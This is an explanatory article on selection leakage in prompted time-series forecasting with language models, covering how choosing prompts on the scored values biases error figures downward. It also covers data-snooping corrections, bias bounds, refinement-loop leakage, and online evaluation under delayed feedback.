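# Choosing Forecasting Prompts by Their Error on the Values Being Forecast

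## How a prompted forecast is made and scored

A time series is a sequence of values in order of time, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's daily temperature. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, can forecast a series if someone writes its past values into a prompt and asks for the next ones. The forecast depends on how the prompt is written as well as on the numbers, so people usually try more than one prompt and then have to choose among them.

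Suppose an analyst has 27 months of a shop's sales. She gives a model the first 24 months and asks it to forecast the next three, once with each of five prompts. She then compares each forecast with the shop's actual sales in months 25 to 27, which were 120, 132 and 126 units.

| Prompt | Month 25 | Month 26 | Month 27 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare numbers | 114 | 126 | 129 | 5 |
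| 2. Sentence with month names | 118 | 135 | 122 | 3 |
| 3. Hint that sales are seasonal | 125 | 140 | 134 | 7 |
| 4. Request to reason in steps | 111 | 124 | 119 | 8 |
| 5. Digits with spaces between them | 127 | 127 | 132 | 6 |

She reports that the model forecasts sales with an average error of 3 units, and her arithmetic is right. But at the end of month 24 she could not have known which of the five prompts to use, and picking one at random would have given an expected error of 5.8, the mean of the last column. Prompt 2 may be better than the others, or it may have been lucky for three months. The results from those months can't show which, because she used them to pick the prompt.

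### Measuring the error

The ground truth is the series' actual values, here 120, 132 and 126. The forecast origin is the time at which the forecast is made (the end of month 24), and the horizon is the number of steps forecast beyond it, here three. The configuration is everything the analyst chooses before forecasting: the prompt, the model, the length of history in the prompt, the number format, and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's answer is.

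The last column of the table is the mean absolute error, or MAE. Write y(t) for the true value at time t, ŷ(t) for the forecast of it, T for the origin and H for the horizon. Then

MAE = (1/H) × ( |y(T+1) − ŷ(T+1)| + … + |y(T+H) − ŷ(T+H)| )

For prompt 2, the three terms are |120 − 118| = 2, |132 − 135| = 3 and |126 − 122| = 4. Their sum is 9, so their mean is 3. Without the absolute values, the overshoot in month 26 would cancel part of the shortfall in the other two months.

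MAE is in the units of the series, so a value of 3 means little without the scale. A common remedy is to divide it by the MAE of a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. If the shop sold 117 units in month 24, repeating 117 gives errors of 3, 15 and 9, for an MAE of 9. Prompt 2's MAE of 3 is a third of that.

### Getting numbers out of a language model

Xue and Salim (2022), in *PromptCast*, turned forecasting into question and answer. Their electricity template gives a range of dates, a client number and 15 daily readings, and asks for the client's consumption on the next day. The model replies with a sentence, and a short script extracts the number. Xue and Salim fine-tuned several language models on such pairs before testing them. They also put the same questions to GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. On one of the three datasets, daily visitor counts, 83% of its replies contained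 no usable number, often because it answered that the figure could not be determined. Its MAE on that dataset was 6.8 visitors, compared with about 5.8 for the fine-tuned models, but this covers only the 17% of questions it answered with a usable number. Xue and Salim therefore report the share of missing forecasts beside the error.

The following year, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) dropped the sentences. Its method, LLMTime, rescales the series, fixes the number of decimals, drops the decimal point, and writes the values as digits with commas between time steps. The model then continues the string. LLMTime draws many continuations, typically 20, and takes the median at each step as the forecast. The median is a sensible choice if forecasts are scored by MAE, since it minimizes expected absolute error. "Zero-shot" means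 that the model is not trained on the series it forecasts.

The format of the digits matters a good deal, and the best format depends on the model. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-3's tokenizer splits the number 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. Changing one digit can change all the splits. Gruver and colleagues therefore put a space between digits so that each digit became its own token, and GPT-3's forecasts improved. LLaMA-2's tokenizer already gives each digit its own token, and adding spaces made that model's forecasts worse.

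In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs...*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a little random noise to the history before writing it into the prompt, and somebody has to choose how much. They tried five noise levels on ETTh2, a standard benchmark of readings from an electricity transformer, and the best level for GPT-4 was the worst for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and vice versa. Noise at 2% of the series' standard deviation improved GPT-4's forecasts by 29% and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4% worse, while noise at 0.5% improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 63% and made GPT-4's 2% worse.

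There is less evidence on the effect of wording alone. Xue and Salim compared their full template with one that leaves out the dates and with a bare list of numbers. For the language model Bart, the electricity MAE was 355, 381 and 383 respectively, a rise of up to 8%, while on city temperatures the rise was under 2%. These differences can't be attributed to wording alone, because the dates carry information and the model was trained separately on each template. Wording has been tested more cleanly in classification, where the model names the type of a series instead of continuing it. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.088 between the best and worst of ten rewordings with the same meaning, on a score (macro F1) that runs from 0 to 1.

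Unlike the tests above, *KairosAgent* (2026) reports almost no effect from rewording. In its system, a language model describes the shape of the series, and a separate forecasting component uses the description. Rewording the descriptions changed the MAE by at most 0.001, from 0.553 to 0.554 on one dataset. Wording probably matters most where the language model itself produces the numbers. Most of the models in the tests above are also several generations old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

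Where these choices affect accuracy, an accuracy figure describes the whole configuration, not the model alone. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that when a study does not disclose its number format, readers can mistake a gain from a different format for a better model. The number of formats the researchers tried also matters, but a description of the final configuration does not include it.

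### Splitting a series in time

Researchers usually divide their data to avoid overestimating a model's accuracy. One part trains the model, a second (validation) guides choices between versions of it, and a third (test) serves only to score the chosen version. A random division often works for photographs or medical records, but the parts of a time series have to follow each other in time. Neighbouring values in a series resemble each other, so a model with access to June and August can estimate July more easily than a real forecaster, who would not yet have the August value.

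Xue and Salim split each of their datasets this way, in the ratio 7:1:2. For city temperatures, the training data run from January 2017 to April 2019, the validation data from May to August 2019, and the test data from September 2019 to April 2020. Within each part, they slide a 16-day window forward one day at a time, using the first 15 days as history and the last as the value to forecast.

Forecasting with an off-the-shelf language model involves no change to its weights, but the configuration still has to be chosen. Gruver and colleagues hold back a test window, take an equally long validation window just before it, and pick the settings under which the model gives the validation outcomes the highest probability. The test outcomes may be used only to score the result. A separate test window is necessary because the validation error, once used to pick the settings, understates the error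 to expect on new data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note the same danger for programs that search over forecasting methods, where repeated search against one validation split can lead to overfitting.

### The admissibility rule and three ways to break it

A forecast may depend only on information available at its origin. Xu and colleagues formalize this rule by defining an information set that contains everything available at the origin: the series so far, any accompanying series, and any text. A forecast is admissible only if it is a function of that set. One way to check is to imagine two worlds with the same history up to the origin and different events afterwards. An admissible procedure gives the same forecast in both, apart from differences due to random sampling.

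Each of the analyst's five forecasts passes this check, since none of the prompts contained anything from after month 24, but the forecast she reported fails it. If the shop had sold 113, 125 and 120 units instead, prompt 4 would have come closest, with an MAE of 1.3, and she would have reported its forecast, although it is the worst in the table above. Her reported forecast would change even though the history stayed the same, because she chose the prompt using the sales being forecast.

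Selection leakage means using test-window outcomes to choose a configuration and then scoring it on those same outcomes. People often confuse it with two other faults that leak future information in different ways and need different remedies.

**Contaminated training data.** The model may have trained on text or data that included the test values, or others that move with them. It can then recall values instead of forecasting them. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for specific economic and financial figures from before its training cut-off, and it often returned them essentially verbatim. Telling the model to respect the historical date did not prevent this.

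Overlap between training and test data is widespread among models built for time series. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published forecasting models, including LLMTime. Of the 401 datasets they identified, 94% had been used to train at least one of the models. One dataset, on Australian electricity demand, was used to train some models and to test others on supposedly unseen data. In documented cases, leaks between training and test data improved scores by over 50%.

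Keeping the test series out of training is not enough either. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid that tested forecasts of the metro figures and left those figures out of training. The MAE was 439 when the bus, road and train figures used for training stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it. This was close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series moved with the metro. In their own experiment, Meyer and colleagues weakened the leak by including only seven stock indices among 484 training series, and forecast the American S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. Training data that extended past the crash still lowered the average MAE for the period up to the start of May, from about 217 to about 190. The size of the effect in large commercial models remains unknown.

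Even if the model is uncontaminated, the prompt can include information that was not available at the forecast origin. Examples are a news article from the following week, a sales figure that was revised later, and values rescaled using the average of the whole series, including the test months. Xu and colleagues call this feature leakage, and they call contamination of the model parametric leakage. The remedy for feature leakage is to date every input and drop any information from after the origin.

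**Selection leakage** can occur even when both the model and the prompt are clean. An auditor could read all the training data and the winning prompt and find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the comparison with the prompts that lost. The selection can also be automated. FLAIRR-TS, for example, is a system that revises its own forecasting prompt over several rounds, so whether it has this leakage depends on which outcomes guide the revisions. Rerunning a single prompt and keeping the answer closest to the actual values has the same effect as trying several prompts, since sampling makes the answers differ.

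The standard way to avoid contamination is to test on a period after the model's training. Meyer and colleagues ask for test data later than the latest training date of any model in the comparison. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends using the model's release date instead, because official cut-off dates are vague and models sometimes contain information from after them. This is good advice, but it does not address selection leakage, as one of Gruver and colleagues' tests shows.

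To rule out memorisation, they tested GPT-3, whose training data ended in September 2021, on the 246 closing prices of the chip maker TSMC for 2022. They considered 32 combinations of settings (four values for each of two scaling parameters, and two levels of precision). Their stated procedure uses prices 187 to 216 to choose one combination and prices 217 to 246, the test window, to score it, so the choice uses nothing from after the forecast origin.

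Suppose they had instead run all 32 combinations on prices 217 to 246 and reported the lowest error. Contamination would still be impossible, because GPT-3's training data would contain nothing from 2022 and the prompt would end at price 216. But nobody could have known on day 216 which combination would have the lowest error. Waiting for fresh data does not prevent this selection leakage. An analyst could file 32 forecasts of next month's prices today and still commit it a month later by publishing only the most accurate one.

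## The case for keeping scored values out of prompt selection

People want an error figure to judge how far off the next forecast is likely to be. On the strict view, it works for this only if the scored values had no part in choosing the forecaster. The analyst's figure of 3 units does not meet this condition, so it is a poor guide for a shop owner planning next month's orders.

Selecting a prompt by its error on the scored values biases the reported error downward, whether or not the analyst intends to mislead. It can also distort comparisons between methods, because the bias tends to grow with the number of configurations tried. A researcher who tries thirty prompts for a new method and one for an old method can find an improvement where there is none.

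### One market history and 3,654 models

Economists faced this problem long before anyone prompted a language model. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, White (2000) defines data snooping as using one set of data more than once to choose or test models, and compares it to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the people who got the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. If he starts with 1,024 people, 32 will have received five correct predictions in a row after five weeks, and some of them may pay for a sixth.

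White's example with real data used daily returns on the S&P 500. He built 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders use, such as recent momentum, and combined them three at a time, which gave 3,654 forecasting models. He scored them on 758 trading days between June 1991 and May 1994. Every model forecast each day from earlier data alone, so all of them satisfy the admissibility rule. Only the choice of the best model used the outcomes being forecast. That model got the direction of the market right on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return.

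The usual test, which treats the model as the only one tried, gives this lead a p-value of 0.0036, meaning that a model with no real advantage would do this well less than once in 250 tries. But the best of 3,654 such models will often do this well. White's method, the Reality Check, estimates how often. It creates 500 artificial test periods by resampling the real days, and in each one records the largest amount by which any model's lead exceeds that model's lead in the real data. These amounts show how large a lead the best model could get by luck alone. In about 20% of the artificial periods, the amount was at least as large as the lead White had observed, so the corrected p-value is 0.204. With squared error as the measure, the correction raised the p-value from 0.107 to 0.367.

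White considered some reuse of data practically unavoidable because a market has only one history. He proposed correcting for the search instead of forbidding reuse, which is less demanding than the strict view. The correction still requires the results of every model tried, including the rejected ones, so someone who tries prompts in a chat window and keeps only the good one cannot apply it.

### Why the lowest error is too low

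The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Let a prompt's true error be its average error over a very large number of windows of the same kind. On any particular test window,

measured error = true error + noise

where the noise averages zero. For a prompt fixed in advance, the measured error is therefore right on average. But an analyst who takes the lowest of several measured errors favours prompts with low true errors and also prompts whose noise happened to be negative. The second preference makes the reported figure too low. Optimism is the amount by which a reported error falls below the error to expect on new data.

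The clearest case is when all K prompts have the same true error μ, so only noise determines which one is selected. Suppose the noise is independent across prompts and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The expected lowest measured error is then μ − m(K) × σ, where m(K) depends only on K. There is no closed formula for m(K) for general K, but its values are well known and never exceed √(2 ln K).

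| Prompts tried (K) | Expected shortfall m(K), in standard deviations | Upper bound √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.794 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.146 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.633 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.035 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few prompts. Choosing among five already biases the error by more than one standard deviation, and going from 10 to 100 adds slightly less than one more. The row for 32 matches the number of settings that Gruver and colleagues considered for the TSMC prices.

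Independence is unrealistic, because all the prompts face the same window. If sales jump for a reason that nothing in the history suggested, all five forecasts will probably miss. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. Each prompt's noise then splits into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the errors up or down together, so it has no influence on which is lowest, and it averages zero. Only the prompt's own part matters, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). Hence

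expected lowest error = μ − m(K) × σ × √(1 − ρ)

When errors have a correlation of 0.5, the optimism is 71% of what it would be for independent errors, and when the correlation is 0.9, it is 32%. Prompts that differ by a comma will produce nearly the same forecasts, so they will cause little optimism however many the analyst tries. White saw a similar effect with models that shared many indicators. Their forecasts resembled each other, and the corrected p-value rose only slowly as he added more models.

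The formula also applies to the analyst's shop example, where the five prompts had errors of 5, 3, 7, 8 and 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the prompts are equally good, that standard deviation estimates σ√(1 − ρ), and the lowest error should fall about 1.163 × 1.9 = 2.2 units below the average by luck alone. Her lowest error was 2.8 below. Five equally good prompts could easily have produced these errors, so she has little reason to think that prompt 2 is better.

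The normal distribution is only an approximation. An MAE can't fall below zero but can occasionally be very large, so the lowest of several errors is usually closer to the average than the table shows. The approximation improves when each error is averaged over many windows.

### A separate choice for every window

A study's optimism depends heavily on how many times it chooses a prompt. Some studies choose one prompt for a whole dataset, while others use per-window selection, choosing a prompt separately for each series or forecast window. If the choices use the scored values, optimism changes very differently under these two designs as the test grows.

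Consider an invented example. Five prompts are equally good, each with a true MAE of 0.40. The error on a single window has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors of different prompts on the same window have a correlation of 0.5. On one window, the lowest of the five errors has an expected value of

0.40 − 1.163 × 0.10 × √0.5 ≈ 0.318

If the researcher instead averages each prompt's error over three independent windows before choosing, the standard deviation falls to 0.10/√3, or about 0.058, and the expected lowest average is about 0.353. With 100 windows, the standard deviation is 0.01.

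| How the researcher chooses the prompt | Expected reported error | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each scored window, for any number of windows | 0.318 | 0.082 |
| Once, by the average over the three scored windows | 0.353 | 0.047 |
| Once, by the average over the 100 scored windows | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| Before seeing any outcomes | 0.400 | 0 |

If one prompt is chosen for all windows, a longer test reduces the effect of luck. A prompt that was lucky on one window is no more likely to be lucky on the next, so hardly any prompt stays lucky across 100 windows. Choosing a prompt separately for each window favors whichever prompt was lucky on that window. The selected prompt's measured error then has an expected value of 0.318 on every window, so the average stays near 0.318, and adding windows only makes it more precise. With 100 windows, the reported error will usually fall between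 0.30 and 0.34, and an ordinary confidence interval around it would exclude the true value of 0.40.

So a study that selects a prompt for each window could report a 20% improvement over a baseline with one fixed prompt, even if every prompt is exactly as good as the baseline. Choosing one prompt by its error across 100 windows would produce a spurious improvement of only 2%. That figure is a fair defence of a mild breach of the strict rule if the windows are independent, but they often aren't. If a researcher forecasts 96 steps ahead and moves the window forward one step at a time, neighbouring test windows share 95 of their 96 scored values, and 100 such windows may hold little more information than two or three separate ones.

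Many designs fall between these extremes. For example, a researcher might choose a prompt for each combination of dataset and horizon and report the average error over all combinations. Adding windows within each combination then reduces the optimism, but adding datasets does not.

### Classifiers tuned on noise

The same arithmetic applies to any model with adjustable settings, and the clearest experiments come from classification. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated gene studies with 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, and 6,000 measurements per sample. The measurements were random numbers with the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

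Varma and Simon estimated the error at each setting by cross-validation, which trains a classifier on most of the samples, predicts those left out, and repeats this until every sample has been left out once. A classifier therefore never predicts a sample it trained on. They kept the setting with the lowest estimate, trained a classifier with it on all 40 samples, and measured its true error on 20,000 fresh ones. They did this for at least 1,000 simulated studies.

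The lowest error estimate averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier, shrunken centroids, and 41.7% for the other, a support vector machine. Both were wrong half the time on fresh samples. In more than a fifth of the simulated studies, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low. Shrunken centroids had the larger bias despite having one adjustable setting to the support vector machine's two, so the number of settings is a poor guide to the size of the bias. The bias nearly disappeared under nested evaluation, which repeats the whole selection without the samples used for scoring. Simulations in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* later gave similar results.

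Varma and Simon also argue that this should happen with any noisy estimate. If K settings have the same true error, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that the lowest estimate is too low is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97% for five settings. If the errors are instead normal with a correlation of 0.5, as in the invented example, the chance with five settings is 83%.

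Pure noise is an extreme case, but Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured the effect on 13 standard benchmark datasets in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They used a classifier with only two settings and compared two protocols. In the leaky protocol, they chose the settings once from all the data and then ran cross-validation with those settings fixed, as researchers sometimes do when they settle the details in a preliminary study. In the clean protocol, they chose the settings again for each training portion, without the samples left out for scoring.

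The leaky protocol gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, with 26.28% against 27.47%. On thyroid data the gap was about half a point, an eighth of the total error. These gaps can be large compared with the differences researchers are usually trying to measure. In a separate comparison without leakage, three learning algorithms differed by only 0.22 points on the breast cancer data. Some of the gap may reflect slightly better settings, since the leaky protocol used slightly more data to choose them.

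Cawley and Talbot also examined a shortcut that many published studies had used with these benchmarks. Researchers chose settings on each of the first five of 100 random splits of the data, then used the median of those choices for all 100 splits. The shortcut lowered the reported error by up to 1.01 points. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to one of the three algorithms and tuned the other two properly, that algorithm looked significantly better than the others, although a fair comparison had found no significant difference. Leakage can't fully explain the lower errors. The shortcut also produced them in a simulation with no overlap between tuning and test data, because a median of five choices is steadier than a single choice. The reported figures were still misleading, since they described a different procedure from the one being compared.

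Neither experiment involved forecasting or language models, so the sizes of the biases don't carry over to prompts. But the same mechanism applies to prompt selection, because it requires only several candidates and a noisy score.

### Better prompts and lucky prompts

Choosing by measured error can still be worthwhile. Suppose that one of the five prompts in the invented example has a true error of 0.36 while the others stay at 0.40, and that the researcher makes one choice based on three windows. The researcher picks the better prompt about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a blind pick. The true error of the chosen prompt averages about 0.380, compared with 0.392 for a blind pick. But the reported error averages about 0.339, so the selection appears to improve on a blind pick by 0.053 when the true improvement is about 0.012.

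With 100 windows, the better prompt wins almost every time, and the reported error is very close to its true error of 0.36. Optimism shrinks as the real differences between prompts grow relative to the noise, because the choice then depends less on luck. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move further apart. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) simulated a choice among 1,000 options, one of them truly better, and found that the bias shrank as they increased that option's advantage.

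White proved that if one model is truly better than the rest, the probability that selecting on measured performance will find it approaches one as the test period grows. The proof assumes a fixed number of models and a series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Most people who choose prompts on a handful of windows have far too little test data to rely on this result.

How often selection finds the best model and how accurately it estimates that model's error are separate questions. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) used ten evaluation methods to choose among 50 forecasting models for each of 3,111 series, based on the earlier 70% of the series. The methods picked the model that turned out best on the remaining 30% only 7 to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. Even so, the average loss in accuracy was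 only 0.28% to 0.58%, so many of the models must have been nearly tied. A wrong choice between nearly tied models loses little accuracy, but such ties are also when the lowest measured error depends most on luck.

Selection can even make forecasts worse if it has too many options. Cawley and Talbot compared their two-setting classifier with a more flexible version with a separate scale setting for every input. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal settings the flexible one would do at least as well. But on 8 of the 13 datasets, the flexible version scored better on the criterion used to choose settings and had a higher error on test data. On heart disease data, the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. A search over long, detailed prompts may carry a similar risk, because there are more ways to fit chance patterns in a few windows.

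### A bound based on information

The formula for the lowest of K errors covers one rule, which is to take the minimum from a fixed list. People choose prompts in less orderly ways. They look at plots, drop some candidates, rewrite others and stop when the results seem good enough. Russo and Zou proved a bound that covers all such procedures:

|expected measured error of the chosen prompt − its expected true error| ≤ σ√(2I)

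Here I is the mutual information between the choice and the measured errors of all the candidates. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and for a choice among K prompts it can't exceed ln K. If the analyst picks the prompt with the lowest measured error and all K prompts are equally likely to be picked, I equals ln K and the bound becomes σ√(2 ln K), shown in the last column of the first table above. If one prompt nearly always has the lowest measured error, the choice depends little on the noise and I is close to zero.

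The bound requires the noise in each measured error to be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Errors that can't exceed a fixed limit meet this requirement for a large enough σ. Errors on a series with rare, enormous jumps may not, though Russo and Zou give a modified bound for somewhat heavier tails. The prompts' errors don't have to be independent. If each measured error is an average over n independent windows, σ/√n replaces σ.

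This also explains why the bias from per-window selection persists as windows are added. A researcher who picks one of K prompts for each of n windows is choosing among K^n combinations, so I can be as large as n ln K. The bound is then (σ/√n) × √(2n ln K) = σ√(2 ln K), which does not depend on n. Adding windows reduces the noise in the average error, but each added window also gives the researcher another chance to pick a prompt that fits the noise.

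The bound can be far higher than the actual optimism. In the invented example, the bound for a single window is 0.179, while the actual optimism is 0.082. Russo and Zou describe a more extreme case, in which an analyst uses one candidate's result only to decide which of the others to report. The choice then carries a lot of information about the results, but there is no bias if the candidates' results are independent.

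The bound supports the strict view, because I and the bias are both zero if the scored values had no influence on the choice. But the bias can also be zero when the values did influence the choice. In another example from the same paper, an analyst looks at the data and reports the average of whichever measurement varied most. For independent normal samples, the average and the variance are independent, so this choice causes no bias. It would be hard to show that a forecaster's informal look at the test window was equally harmless, and excluding the scored values makes that unnecessary.

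### When feedback carries the answer into the prompt

In a refinement loop, a model rewrites its prompt after seeing the errors of earlier prompts. If those errors are computed on the values later used for scoring, the loop can leak much more information about those values than choosing a prompt from a fixed list can.

With a fixed list of prompts, the reported error can't be lower than that of the best forecast the list produces. The lowest MAE from the analyst's five prompts was 3, and seeing the sales figures beforehand could not have lowered it. A loop doesn't have this limit, because it can write what it has learned into a new prompt. A refiner that has seen the outcomes might add "expect a rise" to the prompt. The forecasting model then forecasts a rise, and its error falls because the refiner has passed on part of the answer. At the extreme, the refiner could write that sales will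 be 120, 132 and 126, and the error would be zero.

A refiner that is shown only error scores can still learn about the outcomes. Suppose a sales forecast of 117 for month 25 had an error of 3, and a forecast of 118 had an error of 2. The first error means sales were 114 or 120, and the second means they were 116 or 120, so they must have been 120. An average error over many steps reveals less per round, but the refiner can still learn that raising the whole forecast helps, and write that into the prompt.

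Feedback is much more harmful when it hints at the outcome of a particular window. In *FLAIRR-TS* (Jalori, Verma and Arık, 2025), a refiner sees the earlier prompts and the MAE of each against "recent ground truth". The paper's example of the refiner's advice is to pay closer attention to sudden changes in the last 10% of the input. That advice contains no outcome, and a forecaster could apply it to any window. "Expect a rise" fits only windows in which the series rises. Such hints tend to cancel out when a loop has to produce one prompt for a whole dataset, because they help on some windows and hurt on others, but a loop that runs separately for each window has no such check.

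Russo and Zou model an analyst who queries the same data repeatedly and uses each answer to choose the next query. The information leaked in successive rounds adds up, so their information bound on the bias grows with every round. In the worst case, after k rounds of exact answers from n samples, the error can be on the order of σ√(k/n). If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, it stays near σ/√n. Adding a suitable amount of random noise to the answers reduces the growth from √k to the fourth root of k, so sixteen rounds would multiply the error by roughly two instead of four, ignoring constants. A real refiner may use its feedback much less efficiently than this worst case. But a refiner that receives the actual values can learn far more in one round than the analyst in the model, who receives only a single number per query.

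Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets from a known source and had an optimiser adjust a classifier's settings to lower the cross-validation error. That error kept falling for all 100 steps, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the optimiser fitted peculiarities of the sample. Similarly, if a refinement loop keeps its best-scoring prompt so far, the best score will never get worse, whether or not later prompts forecast any better.

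An auditor may not be able to tell from the final prompt whether the refinement loop leaked scored values into it. A model given only past sales could also write "expect a rise", perhaps because sales rose at the same time last year, and that would be ordinary forecasting. The auditor needs a record of which outcomes the refiner had been given when it wrote the prompt.

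## The case for learning from outcomes as they arrive

Anyone who forecasts regularly sees how earlier forecasts turned out. At the end of month 27, the analyst knows what the shop sold in months 25 to 27, so she can legitimately compare all five prompts on those months and use the best one for months 28 to 30. If she instead tests her method with the prompt frozen at month 24, she measures the error of a procedure she would never follow in practice.

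Adapting can also improve accuracy. According to *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), people usually leave foundation models, which are large forecasting models trained on many series, unchanged once they are in use. The paper's method, AdapTS, adjusts such a model's forecasts as outcomes arrive, and it improved the forecasts in every experiment. In *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022) use no separate test set. They let the model keep learning because patterns in a series change, and they judge it by its accumulated errors.

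### Forecast, score, then learn

The statistician Philip Dawid developed the theory behind this kind of testing in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". His prequential principle is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes that followed. In practice, the forecaster issues a forecast, records its error when the outcome arrives, and only then learns from that outcome. This order allows every value to be used for both scoring and learning.

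Suppose the analyst always uses the prompt with the lowest average error so far, and starts with prompt 1 because she has no record yet. The first row below repeats the errors from her original test, and the other two rows are invented.

| Months | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt she uses | Error she records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–27 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
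| 28–30 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 31–33 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Her recorded errors average about 5.7. Picking the best prompt for each row in hindsight would give 3.3, but she never issued those forecasts. Picking prompts at random would give an expected error of about 5.5, so her record shows that her rule did not help over these nine months.

The record has no optimistic bias, because she chooses each prompt before the next three months of values arrive, when luck in them can't yet affect her choice. She can repeat this for as many rounds as she likes, unlike an analyst who keeps querying the same data, because every score comes from values that no earlier choice has used.

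This holds only if she fixes the learning rule in advance. If she tried thirty rules on the same nine months and published the one with the lowest average error, there would still be selection leakage, but from selecting among rules instead of prompts. The average also includes the early rounds, when the procedure had little to learn from, so it may poorly estimate the error of her final prompt.

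### Complete feedback arrives H steps late

An outcome may influence a forecast only if it was known when the forecast was made. Sales in month 26 may guide a forecast made at the end of month 27, but not one made at the end of month 25. If the shop's accounts take a further month to appear, the analyst can't use the month 26 figure until the end of month 27.

With a horizon of H steps, the outcomes of a forecast made at time t arrive one by one from t+1 to t+H, and its full error is known only at t+H. If the analyst makes a new three-month forecast every month, this is what she knows at the end of month 27:

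| Forecast made at end of month | Months forecast | Outcomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25–27 | 3 of 3 |
| 25 | 26–28 | 2 of 3 |
| 26 | 27–29 | 1 of 3 |
| 27 | 28–30 | 0 of 3 |

In general, the newest forecast with a complete score at time t is the one made at t−H. On monthly data with a 12-month horizon, that forecast is a year old. A forecaster could also use partial scores from newer forecasts, but these mainly cover the first steps, and the best prompt for next month may not be the best for three months ahead.

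*Unmix Drift* (2026) treats this delay as a basic condition of online forecasting, in which a model updates as data arrive. Among the several ways it describes of coping with the delay is PROCEED, a method that compares the current input with the input to the latest forecast whose outcomes are all known, then adjusts the model according to how far the series has moved since then.

### How earlier studies ignored the delay

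*Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) showed that several studies of online forecasting ignored this delay. The paper illustrates the old protocol, which Pham and colleagues also used, with a model that reads five values and forecasts the next four. At time 10, the model reads values 3 to 7 and forecasts values 8 to 11, although values 8 to 10 are already known. At time 11, the researchers score the forecast and train the model on values 8 to 11. The model then forecasts values 9 to 12, and at time 12 the researchers score it on all four, although it has already trained on values 9 to 11.

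When the horizon is H, the model has already trained on H−1 of the H values that each score covers, or 47 of 48 when H is 48. The problem disappears when H is 1. Lau and colleagues note that the old protocol follows the conventions of online learning for tasks such as classification, where the full answer is available before the next prediction.

Under their corrected protocol, the model at time 10 reads values 6 to 10 and forecasts values 11 to 14. At time 11 it may learn from value 11 but nothing later, and the researchers score the forecast only at time 14. They compared several ways of learning under this rule. The simplest, delayed updating, trains on each forecast window H steps later, when all its outcomes are known. Their method, DSOF, trains on random batches of recent complete windows. It also makes small corrections from the newest value, using the model's own forecasts in place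 of the values still missing.

The table gives the mean squared error of DLinear, a simple linear model, on ETTh2, the electricity transformer benchmark. This measure averages the squares of the errors, so large errors get more weight.

| How the model learns during the test | H = 1 | H = 24 | H = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.470 | 2.269 | 3.389 |
| Delayed updating | 0.386 | 3.038 | 6.251 |
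| DSOF | 0.365 | 1.701 | 3.082 |

Delayed updating lowered the error by 18% at a horizon of one step, but raised it by 34% at 24 steps and by 84% at 48 steps. *Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same leak and warned that without the leak, online methods can do worse than models that never update.

Delayed updating also made DLinear's error explode on road traffic data at a horizon of one step, where the delay is shortest, so the delay is not the only cause of such failures. Training on one window at a time may itself be unstable. But with a different model, PatchTST, delayed updating nearly halved the error on ETTh2 at 24 steps, from 5.213 to 2.759.

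DSOF had a lower error than the frozen model in 118 of 126 combinations of dataset, model and horizon. Learning from outcomes can therefore help even without the leak. But this comparison favours methods that keep learning, because the frozen models trained on only the first 20% of each series and then forecast the last 75%.

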